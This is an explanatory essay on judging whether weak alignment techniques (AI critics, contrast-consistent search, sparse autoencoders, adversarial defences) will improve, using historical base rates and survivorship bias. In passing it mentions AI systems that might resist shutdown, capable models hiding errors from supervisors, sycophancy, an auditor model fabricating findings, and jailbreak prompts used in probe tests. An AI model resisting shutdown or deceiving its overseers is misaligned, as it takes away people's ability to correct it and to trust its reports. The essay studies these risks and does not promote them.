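# Deciding whether a weak alignment technique will improve with scale or effort

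## The decision and its two possible mistakes

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or for checking whether it does. Many of these techniques perform poorly when researchers first try them. Some improve later because models grow or people keep working on the method, and others never improve enough to matter. Researchers usually have to decide which techniques to keep before they know which will improve enough.

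Suppose a team builds a checker, a language model that reads another model's work and points out mistakes. To test it, the team plants errors in documents and counts how many the checker misses. The smallest version misses nearly all of them. Each larger version misses fewer, but even the largest one the team can afford misses most, so nobody could rely on the checker today.

Real starting points can be about this weak. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) took peer-reviewed machine-learning papers, inserted errors that each invalidated a key claim, and asked five leading models of the time to find them. The best model, GPT-5, included the faulty passage in its top ten guesses 39.1% of the time and in its top three 19.2% of the time.

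The team with the checker can continue, giving it more people and computing time in the expectation that it will become good enough. It can run a further test, such as one on a bigger model, and then decide. It can set the method aside until some stated condition changes. Or it can stop. Setting a method aside differs from stopping because the method is kept for possible later use. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues for keeping some alignment methods in reserve, using resistance to shutdown as its example. It is unclear whether today's training methods will produce AI systems that resist shutdown. If they do, developers will want another training method ready to switch to.

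### What the techniques are for

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers feed it huge amounts of text and adjust the weights until it is good at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has broad knowledge but behaves erratically and follows instructions badly, so developers shape its behaviour in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main post-training tools. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples, and reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others.

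In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Training then pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is an alignment technique that developers use almost everywhere, and it depends on people recognising good work.

Human reviewers often miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code and still caught far fewer planted bugs than language models did. The researchers also ran a model trained to write critiques on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had marked as flawless. Where the model flagged a problem, a second rater who read its critique marked the answer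 down substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques did so in only 6% of cases.

Scalable oversight is the attempt to fix this. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. Critics are one approach. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns from the labels of a less capable supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform that supervisor. Other alignment techniques examine the model's internal activity instead. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this activity as a short list of active features, ideally each with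 a meaning that people can read.

### Scale and effort

A technique can improve with scale, as models get larger or use more data and computation while the method stays the same, or with effort, as people change the method. A technique may improve in one of these ways without improving in the other.

Scale improved self-critique, in which a model judges its own answers, on one task but not on another. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) tested it on several sizes of Google's PaLM-2 models. Larger models were better at judging their own answers to school mathematics problems, but on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every size did about as well as guessing. The paper's hypothesis is that the models' false beliefs caused both their wrong answers to these questions and their failure to judge those answers correctly.

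*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is a clear example of effort improving alignment techniques without scale. In it, AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The models being trained stayed small, at roughly two to seven billion weights, and every method got the same training time, about half an hour on one chip. Scores still improved on all ten problems as the agents tried more methods. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

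McAleese and colleagues measured the effects of model size and training method on the same task. Larger critic models missed fewer planted bugs. The team also had contractors plant subtle bugs in model-written code and rank critiques of it, then trained the critic on those rankings. At a fixed model size, this training greatly reduced the number of bugs missed. Matching that result through size alone would have taken about thirty times as much pre-training compute, according to an extrapolation the researchers call naive. A team that tested only the effect of size would have concluded that success was far off, although a change in training method could achieve it immediately.

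The distinction also determines whether waiting helps. If scale alone improves a technique, a team can set it aside and test it again next year on the larger models the rest of the industry has built, but a technique that needs effort will be just as weak next year unless somebody works on it. "Scale" is also less clearly defined than it was. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger training runs, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each question, so two models of the same size can now differ a lot in capability.

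### Where a rising curve can go

Before projecting how the checker will improve, the team needs to know how well it must perform to be useful for its real purpose. This target depends heavily on the purpose. A checker that finds 40% of serious errors may be a good addition to three other safeguards but a terrible replacement for them. The target should also account for false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) does this for OpenAI's automated code reviewer. It considers a comment worth making when the chance that it is correct, times the loss it would prevent, exceeds the effort of a person checking it plus the chance that it is wrong times the damage from a false alarm.

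The team also needs a baseline, the simplest competing method, tuned with equal care. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in 24 medical prediction models. It had three attempts at each and succeeded in 69 of 72 (96%). That result is less impressive beside an ordinary audit script, which found all 24, though the script's design all but guaranteed this.

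Once a target and a baseline are set, the best outcome for a rising curve is to reach the target. OpenAI's code critics are the closest example. The 2024 critic handled short snippets, and Trębacz and colleagues, who worked on its successor, described it as unsuitable for practical use. They gave the successor access to whole code repositories and the ability to run code, and trained it to raise fewer false alarms. By December 2025 it was reviewing every proposed code change at OpenAI, and authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This meets the fairly modest target of being useful to engineers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so whether the reviewer counts as one depends on how broadly "scalable oversight" is defined.

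A curve can also level off below the target. The cause may be a bottleneck, which more scale or effort can remove, or a ceiling, which is a limit set by the technique's design, and both can produce the same flat line on a graph. The early code reviewers had a bottleneck. They saw only the changed lines, so they missed how a change affected the rest of the program, and access to the whole repository fixed this. If the hypothesis about self-critique is right, that technique has a ceiling, because a larger model may hold fewer false beliefs but its critique will still miss the ones that remain.

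A technique can also reach the target too late. An oversight method that matures a year after developers deploy the systems it was meant to oversee has failed, even if it eventually works well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) raises this worry about the popular plan to leave the hardest alignment problems to future AI researchers. Those researchers might need more time than companies in a race have. The target can also move in the meantime. For example, OpenAI's reviewer and the code-writing system it checks are the same underlying model, so both get more capable together.

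Lastly, scale can make a problem worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which language models get worse as they grow, discusses a mild example in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but prompts that already contained subtle bugs led to worse code than clean prompts did, and this gap widened with size. In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that imitates the data better is more likely to continue buggy code with more bugs. A larger model gets better at whatever its training rewards, which can make its behavior worse where that differs from what people want.

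### Quitting too early and persisting too long

The team cannot know in advance whether the method will improve with scale or effort, so it may quit a method that would have worked or persist with one that would not.

Let p be the chance that the technique reaches its target in time, L the net loss from dropping a technique that would have worked, and C the loss from continuing with one that fails. Quitting has an expected loss of p × L, and persisting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Persisting has the lower expected loss when p is greater than C / (C + L). If L is ten times C, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. So a team can reasonably continue with a technique that will probably fail, though it cannot continue with all such techniques at once.

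That is because C consists mostly of other work left undone. Roughly 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, by a count that leaves out many university researchers. If a good team spends two years on a hopeless method, some better method goes without that work. Persisting can also do harm if people start to trust the weak technique. Trębacz and colleagues worry that engineers may come to treat a clean review from the code reviewer as a guarantee.

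The loss from quitting too soon is harder to see. If a project drags on, somebody eventually notices the years of disappointing results, but there is rarely anyone left to find out that an abandoned project would have worked. Quitting too soon is also an easy mistake to make, because a poor result may come from the test rather than the technique. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers. The language model they tested found half of the errors when it got the papers one at a time. On large batches it found 2.8%, and it reported absurdities that appeared in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel". A team that had run only the large batches would have had good reason to give up.

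AI labour is now reducing C. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one of their automated researchers at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human experts. At that price a team can afford to persist with many more doubtful ideas. The saving is most certain where a benchmark can show whether an idea worked, as it could for the ten failures they studied. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that in other parts of alignment research, AI agents may produce arguments that people can't evaluate. Where that happens, cheaper labour does little for a team, because the team can't tell whether an idea worked.

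### Tests on stand-ins

Engineers in most fields face some version of this decision, but they can usually test the thing they care about. Alignment researchers often can't, because the systems that matter most to them, ones that broadly outperform their supervisors and may be trying to mislead them, do not exist yet. Bowman and colleagues note that with present models, scalable oversight is often both unnecessary and cumbersome. Hubinger says what is missing is ground truth. Developers can fix a fault and check again when a person can read a record of what a model did and see that it misbehaved, but not when the system is cleverer than the reader.

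Every test therefore uses a stand-in. One is a sandwiching experiment, which compares experts with a non-expert who has a model's help. Another is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave, so that they know what a good technique should find. Some researchers think the gap between stand-in and reality is small. They argue that each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last, so a trusted model can help supervise its successor, and developers can learn from failures along the way. This argument is reasonable for failures people notice but less reassuring about the ones they miss, which are the reason for wanting scalable oversight.

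Stand-ins can mislead even about systems that already exist. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the bugs people had caught in ordinary ChatGPT output. Their critic, trained mostly on planted bugs, learned to ignore many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. In a more direct test, contractors had to pick the correct one of two programs for difficult competition problems. The critic was good at finding planted bugs, but it did not significantly help the contractors choose.

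## Past methods that grew and past methods that stalled

The team with the checker will have few results of its own when it needs a value for p, the chance that its technique will become good enough in time. It can get a rough estimate by counting how many earlier methods went on to improve. A few of these methods are alignment techniques, but most come from AI research in general, which has a longer record.

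### Methods that grew

Neural networks took more than fifty years to mature. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, which multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. After 50 trials it could distinguish cards marked on the left from those marked on the right. Many researchers lost interest after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs in 1969 about what perceptrons cannot do. A single layer, for example, cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

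The proofs showed limits on networks with one layer. Networks with more layers could overcome these limits once people knew how to train them, but the training method, backpropagation, did not become widely known until 1986. Three years later, a group at Bell Labs used it to train a network to read handwritten postcode digits with an error rate of about 5%. For the next two decades, though, rival methods did about as well on many problems and were easier to use.

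The change came in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories and get five guesses at each. The winning error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, so progress looked slow. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that got 15.3%, while the runner-up got 26.2%. They had 1.2 million labelled photographs, two graphics processors and several improvements to the training method, so scale and effort both contributed. In both 1975 and 2005, there had been decent evidence that neural networks were a dead end.

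Language-model pretraining grew much faster, and the gains were visible at the time. OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) had 117 million weights and needed further training on labelled examples for each task. With GPT-2 (2019), which had 1.5 billion weights, OpenAI tried skipping that step, with mostly poor results. GPT-2 got 4.1% right on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. But the smallest version got no more than 1%, and scores on most tasks rose fairly steadily with size. GPT-3 (2020), which had much the same design and 175 billion weights, got 14.6% without worked examples and 29.9% with some in the prompt. All of today's leading language models start with pretraining.

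Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depended more on effort to improve. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare short clips of a program playing Atari games. With about 5,500 comparisons per game, the program learned some games about as well as one trained on the real score, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. In 2019 OpenAI first used the method to train summarisers, which mostly learned to copy sentences from the article. Better data collection and stronger base models fixed much of this. By 2022 raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

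A team that had tested feedback training only on small models could easily have dropped it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied it to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. They used seven standard tests of language, knowledge and reasoning to measure the alignment tax, the capability a model loses when developers train it to behave better. Small models lost a lot. The models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved when the prompts had no worked examples, and did about as well as before when they had them. Feedback training also made small models worse at programming and large ones better, although the gain was modest and a well-chosen prompt did slightly better.

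Bai and colleagues warned that work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. They also gave reasons for caution about their own result. Their raters had compared answers written by 52-billion-weight models, so the data may have suited large models best. Their multiple-choice format also helped large models and hurt small ones, which made some improvements look more sudden than they were. Still, an earlier Anthropic study is consistent with their result. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest interventions, such as a prompt containing sample conversations, brought larger benefits as models grew.

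Feedback training succeeded years ago at producing helpful chatbots, but nobody has shown that it will reliably supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* praises the technique for making models both safer and more useful but concedes that it "probably won't scale". Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn that raters' mistakes may become a bigger problem as tasks get more complex.

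### Methods that stalled

Expert systems, which were programs built from if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists, performed well early on. In a 1979 evaluation of MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics, judges who did not know the source of each recommendation rated 65% of MYCIN's as acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of the human doctors. Companies then built many such systems in the 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation's system for configuring computers grew to more than 6,000 rules, and its engineers expected to change about half of them every year. Every extension needed more expert time, and new rules could interact badly with old ones, so the systems became harder to improve as they grew. Hand-written rules are still used for narrow tasks, such as in tax software and warnings about drug interactions.

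Capsule networks had a famous inventor, Geoffrey Hinton, and a good first result. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number, whereas a capsule outputs several, which can record properties such as an object's position and angle. The outputs of capsules for parts, such as a nose and a mouth, are supposed to be consistent with the same whole, such as a face. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton got a 0.25% error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, seven of their networks combined got 89.4% right, about the same as ordinary networks when researchers first tried them on it.

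Capsules did not go on to improve as ordinary networks had, though a team in 2017 could reasonably have hoped they would. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report that nobody had managed to scale the original design to datasets of a more realistic size, despite major efforts. They also found that the trained networks lacked the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was the main reason to use capsules. They conclude that scaling the design beyond toy examples is most likely impossible.

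Work on capsules continues on a small scale. *MSPCaps* (2025) introduced a new capsule design and reported what it calls a new best of 88.71% on CIFAR-10, using the smaller of its two networks. Ordinary classifiers have reached 99.5%, though with far larger networks. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) still uses capsules as a component because they work well on small datasets. So capsules have found a niche, as methods that stall often do.

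Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is the clearest stalled case among alignment techniques. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model internally represents as true, even when its output is false, without relying on people to know the right answers. They gave the model each yes-or-no question twice, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No", and recorded its internal activity both times. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to output p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is true. The probe saw no correct answers. Training only minimised this quantity:

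(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues expected that a model's representation of truth would meet both conditions and that few other features would.

Early results for CCS were encouraging. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS applied to the same model did not get worse, which was roughly the behaviour people wanted from a lie detector.

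A year later Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the training objective does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter q, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it does not. The two outputs always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the training loss is zero, the best possible score. A probe that detects the letter q therefore does as well in training as one that detects truth.

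Farquhar and colleagues tested which property a probe finds in practice. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of questions about whether film reviews were positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of them had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes learned Alice's opinion instead. These experiments used a model with 70 billion weights, and smaller models often gave similar results, so there was no sign that scale would help.

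Researchers have kept working on CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that its accuracy ranges from about 50% to 100% depending on the dataset, and that it fails where the paired statements differ in more than one main respect. Their reformulation made the results stable from run to run but left accuracy about the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) selected CCS probes that did well on general factual questions and found that many fell below chance on such questions after a long conversation.

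Newer methods share some of these problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a successor that searches for labels that are logically consistent and predict one another. On some standard tests it works about as well as training on correct labels. But when its developers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, a preference the model had no way to know, it did no better than guessing. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and several later methods on data with distracting features, data where nearly all examples had the same answer, and questions with no definite answer. None of the methods performed reliably well on any of the three.

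The last stalled case is the defence of image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. By 2018 researchers had published many defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that the ICLR conference had accepted that year. Attackers usually calculate which changes to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences worked by making this calculation fail, for example by adding randomness, which left the underlying weakness in place. Before the conference met, Athalye and colleagues posted results showing that they had completely broken six of the seven and partly broken the other by approximating the missing information.

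The two defences that held were both forms of adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered images. The better one still got only 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images right. Adversarial training has improved slowly since. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% by training on 300 million synthetic images, which took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that matching people, who get about 90% right, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Some of the remaining errors come from the test, because some attacks change an image so much that the original label no longer fits.

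*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best classifier on the standard leaderboard now gets 75.28% of attacked images right. The protection lowers its accuracy on unaltered images to 93.6%, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

| Method | Early result | Trend at the time | What changed | Later result |
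|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1958: told left-marked from right-marked cards | Long flat periods | More layers, data and computing power | 2012: 15.3% ImageNet error; runner-up 26.2% |
| Language-model pretraining | 2019: 4.1% on Natural Questions | Rising with size | Over 100 times as many weights | 2020: 14.6%, or 29.9% with examples; now universal |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017: learned some Atari games, failed at Qbert | Uneven | Better data and base models | 2022: raters preferred a model to one over 100 times larger; now standard |
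| Expert systems | 1979: 65% of advice acceptable; best doctor 62.5% | Rising as engineers added rules | Upkeep grew with the number of rules | Narrow uses |
| Capsule networks | 2017: 89.4% on CIFAR-10 | Promising on small images | Attempts to scale failed | 2025: 88.71% from a small network; ordinary networks reach 99.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 2022: 71.2%; asking directly 67.2% | Promising | Tests with distracting features | 2025: from 100% down to chance, depending on the dataset |
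| Image defences that blocked attackers' calculations | 2018: seven accepted at one conference | Apparently strong | Better attacks | Six broken, one partly broken |
| Adversarial training of image classifiers | 2018: 47% under attack | Slow rise | Larger models, synthetic images | 2026: 75.28% under attack |

### Testing the bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why some AI methods grow. It argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a general method that can use far more computation overtakes these systems, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two general methods that can grow in this way.

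Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, methods that tried to capture human understanding of the game lost to massive search in 1997, and the same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

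Several of the cases above fit this pattern. Expert systems consisted almost entirely of human knowledge. Capsule networks were designed around a theory of how people see objects, and ordinary networks with fewer built-in assumptions overtook them. GPT-3 beat GPT-2 almost entirely by being larger.

CCS is an exception to Sutton's lesson. It is a learning method, contains almost no human knowledge, and runs on models of any size, so it looks promising by his criteria. It failed because many things other than truth satisfy its objective, and more computation only satisfies the same objective better. This problem hardly arises in Sutton's four fields, where researchers can check whether a program won the game or transcribed the word correctly. Alignment researchers often have no such score, which limits how far the lesson applies to their techniques.

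Adversarial training is awkward for Sutton in another way. It is general and does improve with computation, but small improvements take enormous amounts of it. A method can therefore fit the bitter lesson and still improve too slowly for a team that needs it within five years. Sutton writes about the long run but gives no way to tell how long that is. Someone who correctly chose neural networks in 1958 would have waited until 2012 for the results to justify the choice.

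Feedback training only partly fits the pattern. It uses learning and benefits from larger models, but it also needs a steady supply of human judgement, which does not get cheaper as chips improve. Much of its progress came from people collecting that judgement more carefully.

The cases suggest three things to check besides whether a method can use more computation. The first is whether a perfect score on the training objective would give people what they want. Doing well at next-word prediction gave them much of it, but a perfect score on the CCS objective did not guarantee any of it. The second is whether anyone is trying to defeat the method, since the broken image defences did well until attackers adapted to them. The third is what each improvement requires. A method that needs more chips has better prospects than one that needs more expert time, provided the number of chips isn't absurd.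 Eight cases can't prove these criteria are right, and it is easy to find a pattern after the fact, but the criteria do explain the cases that Sutton's rule gets wrong.

### The missing failures

About three in eight of the weak methods in the table improved with scale or effort. That fraction is a very poor estimate of how often weak methods improve in general, because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible.

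Most failed methods leave almost no record, unlike successful ones, which are documented in papers, histories and prizes. A researcher tries an idea for three months, gets poor results, and moves on without writing it up. The failures in the table are famous because somebody well known proposed them, or because they looked promising enough to be worth refuting. Sutton's four examples have the same selection bias. All are fields where search or learning eventually worked best, and he does not count the general, computation-intensive methods that people tried and forgot.

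Weak methods look more promising than they are when historians cover successes more often than failures. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 methods start out weak and 20 of them eventually work. Historians write about 15 of the 20 successes but only 8 of the 80 failures. Someone who reads all the histories finds 15 successes in 23 cases and concludes that about 65% of weak methods work, when the true figure is 20%.

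The correction is simple in principle. Let a be the share of successes that get recorded and b the share of failures. Then

true odds of success = recorded odds × (b / a)

In the example, the recorded odds are 15 to 8, a is 0.75 and b is 0.1, which gives true odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. In practice nobody knows b, because counting unrecorded failures would require a record of them. So nobody can compute a true base rate for alignment techniques, or for AI methods in general.

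There is also a bias in the other direction, because some abandoned methods would have worked if people had kept going, and these count as failures or are left out. A table drawn up in 1975 would have listed neural networks among the stalled methods. Capsule networks might leave that group one day, though after nine years it seems unlikely.

The least biased evidence comes from following a complete group of methods from the start. Athalye and colleagues came close to this by taking every defence at one conference that met their conditions, rather than the ones people remembered, and reporting what happened to each. Their count leaves out defences that the conference rejected, two that had mathematical guarantees, and one that made a weaker claim. Alignment researchers could do the same with, for example, every oversight method presented at a conference in 2024.

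### Getting a rough prior anyway

A rough estimate of how likely the technique is to improve is a better starting point than a general impression, because the team can correct it later. To make the estimate, the team needs a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to its own to be informative. The choice of class can change the estimate more than anything else.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, claimed that most practical alignment techniques have scaled quite well, with CCS as a possible exception. The commenter's examples were feedback training, training on AI feedback guided by written principles, steering a model by editing its internal activity, adversarial training and prompting. The commenter was most confident about models that do not yet deceive people. Results from Askell and colleagues and from Bai and colleagues support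 the claim for prompting and feedback training.

That makes five successes and one failure. With so few cases, a common precaution is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keeps the estimate away from 0% and 100%. This gives 6 in 8, or 75%. But "practical" techniques are mostly the ones that worked well enough for people to keep using them, so the class has survivorship bias. If failures are a fifth as likely as successes to make such a list, there were about five failures, and the estimate drops to 6 in 12, or 50%. The one-fifth is a guess, and trying a few other values would show how much it affects the estimate.

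Defences against an opponent who adapts are another candidate. None of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied has led to a classifier that reliably resists attacks, even after eight years of work on the best of them. The same precaution gives 1 in 11, or about 9%. A more generous team might count the two defences that nobody broke as successes, which gives 3 in 11, or 27%.

So the same checker might start at 50% or at 9%, and the team has to choose between them by asking what the checker is for. If it will look for honest mistakes, it resembles the techniques on the commenter's list, and might itself use feedback training. If it has to catch a capable model that has learned to hide its errors, the image defences are the better comparison. A team that thinks the two uses are equally likely can average the figures and start at about 30%.

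A broader reference class contains more cases, but they are less similar to the technique being judged. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 LessWrong post, uses a very broad class, comparing progress on alignment as a whole with progress on other hard problems after a similar amount of effort. That may help someone judge the field's prospects, but it is less useful for judging a single technique, since a field can succeed while most of its techniques fail. A narrow class, such as critics trained to find planted errors, would contain only a handful of cases, most of them too recent to have an outcome.

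How precise the prior must be depends on the stakes. If quitting too early is ten times as bad as persisting too long, as in the earlier example, a team with a prior of 30% or 50% should continue, and one with a prior of 9% is at the break-even point. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a team with a prior of 30% needs better evidence before it commits.

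## Choosing a measure that would reveal real progress

Tracking a technique's scores as it develops gives better evidence about whether it will improve, but only if the scores rise when the technique becomes more useful. In research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), scores rose without a matching gain in usefulness. During 2023 and 2024, researchers kept designing SAEs that scored better on the standard measures. In 2025, several groups tried SAEs on practical tasks and found that much simpler methods usually worked better.

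### What a sparse autoencoder does

Each layer of a language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. People can't read the information in an activation number by number, because most of the numbers respond to many unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers. Each concept would have its own direction, a particular pattern across the whole list, and the activation would be the sum of the patterns for the few concepts relevant to the text.

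An SAE is an attempt to work backwards from the sum to the concepts. Its first part, the encoder, turns an activation, x, into a much longer list, z, whose entries are called features. There are often tens of thousands of features, and training pushes all but a few of them to zero for any given word. The second part, the decoder, stores one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the value of its feature and adds up the results, which gives x̂, an approximate copy of the original activation. A common version of training minimises

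‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second term penalizes active features. It is the sum of the feature values multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the SAE could make a good copy by switching on thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy worse. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest features, setting the rest to zero.

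Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should find. After training, they collect the texts on which a feature is most active and usually have a language model describe what those texts have in common. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) mentions features for Arabic text, citations in scientific papers, and the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature in one of its models, the chatbot brought up the bridge in every answer. People hoped SAEs would help with safety by letting them read what a model was representing internally, including things its output did not reveal, such as an intention to deceive.

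### Better scores, unclear progress

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model actually uses, so researchers could not check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found them. They relied on two quantities from training, reconstruction error and sparsity (how few features are active at once). Because it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse, a new design counted as better if it had lower error at the same sparsity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024.

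Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) expresses some regret about that work. The team found designs with lower error and showed that SAEs still worked on very large models. But six months in, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable, which was the reason for studying them. Zero error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what people could do with an error that was lower but still above zero.

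### Tests against simpler methods

Members of the same team then chose a task that matters independently of SAEs. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) compares two ways of detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. One uses ordinary linear probes, which read the activation directly, and the other uses probes that read a small number of SAE features.

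The team expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it might rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to that. To test this, the team trained the probes on one set of prompts, some containing jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). It then tested them on prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. The new prompts also included harmless ones that looked dangerous, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

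The score was the chance that a probe would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The linear probe got 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, they did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. The SAEs' training data had included no real conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

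Smith and colleagues decided to put much less work into SAEs, though they say this result alone would not have been enough reason to do so. Other groups were finding similar problems on other tasks, and the few clear successes were mostly on narrow or artificial tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where they beat a simple method.

The result has two caveats. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe. The comparison also slightly favored the linear probe. The team had noticed from SAE features that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and it removed this and other accidental differences before the final test. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned to rely on them.

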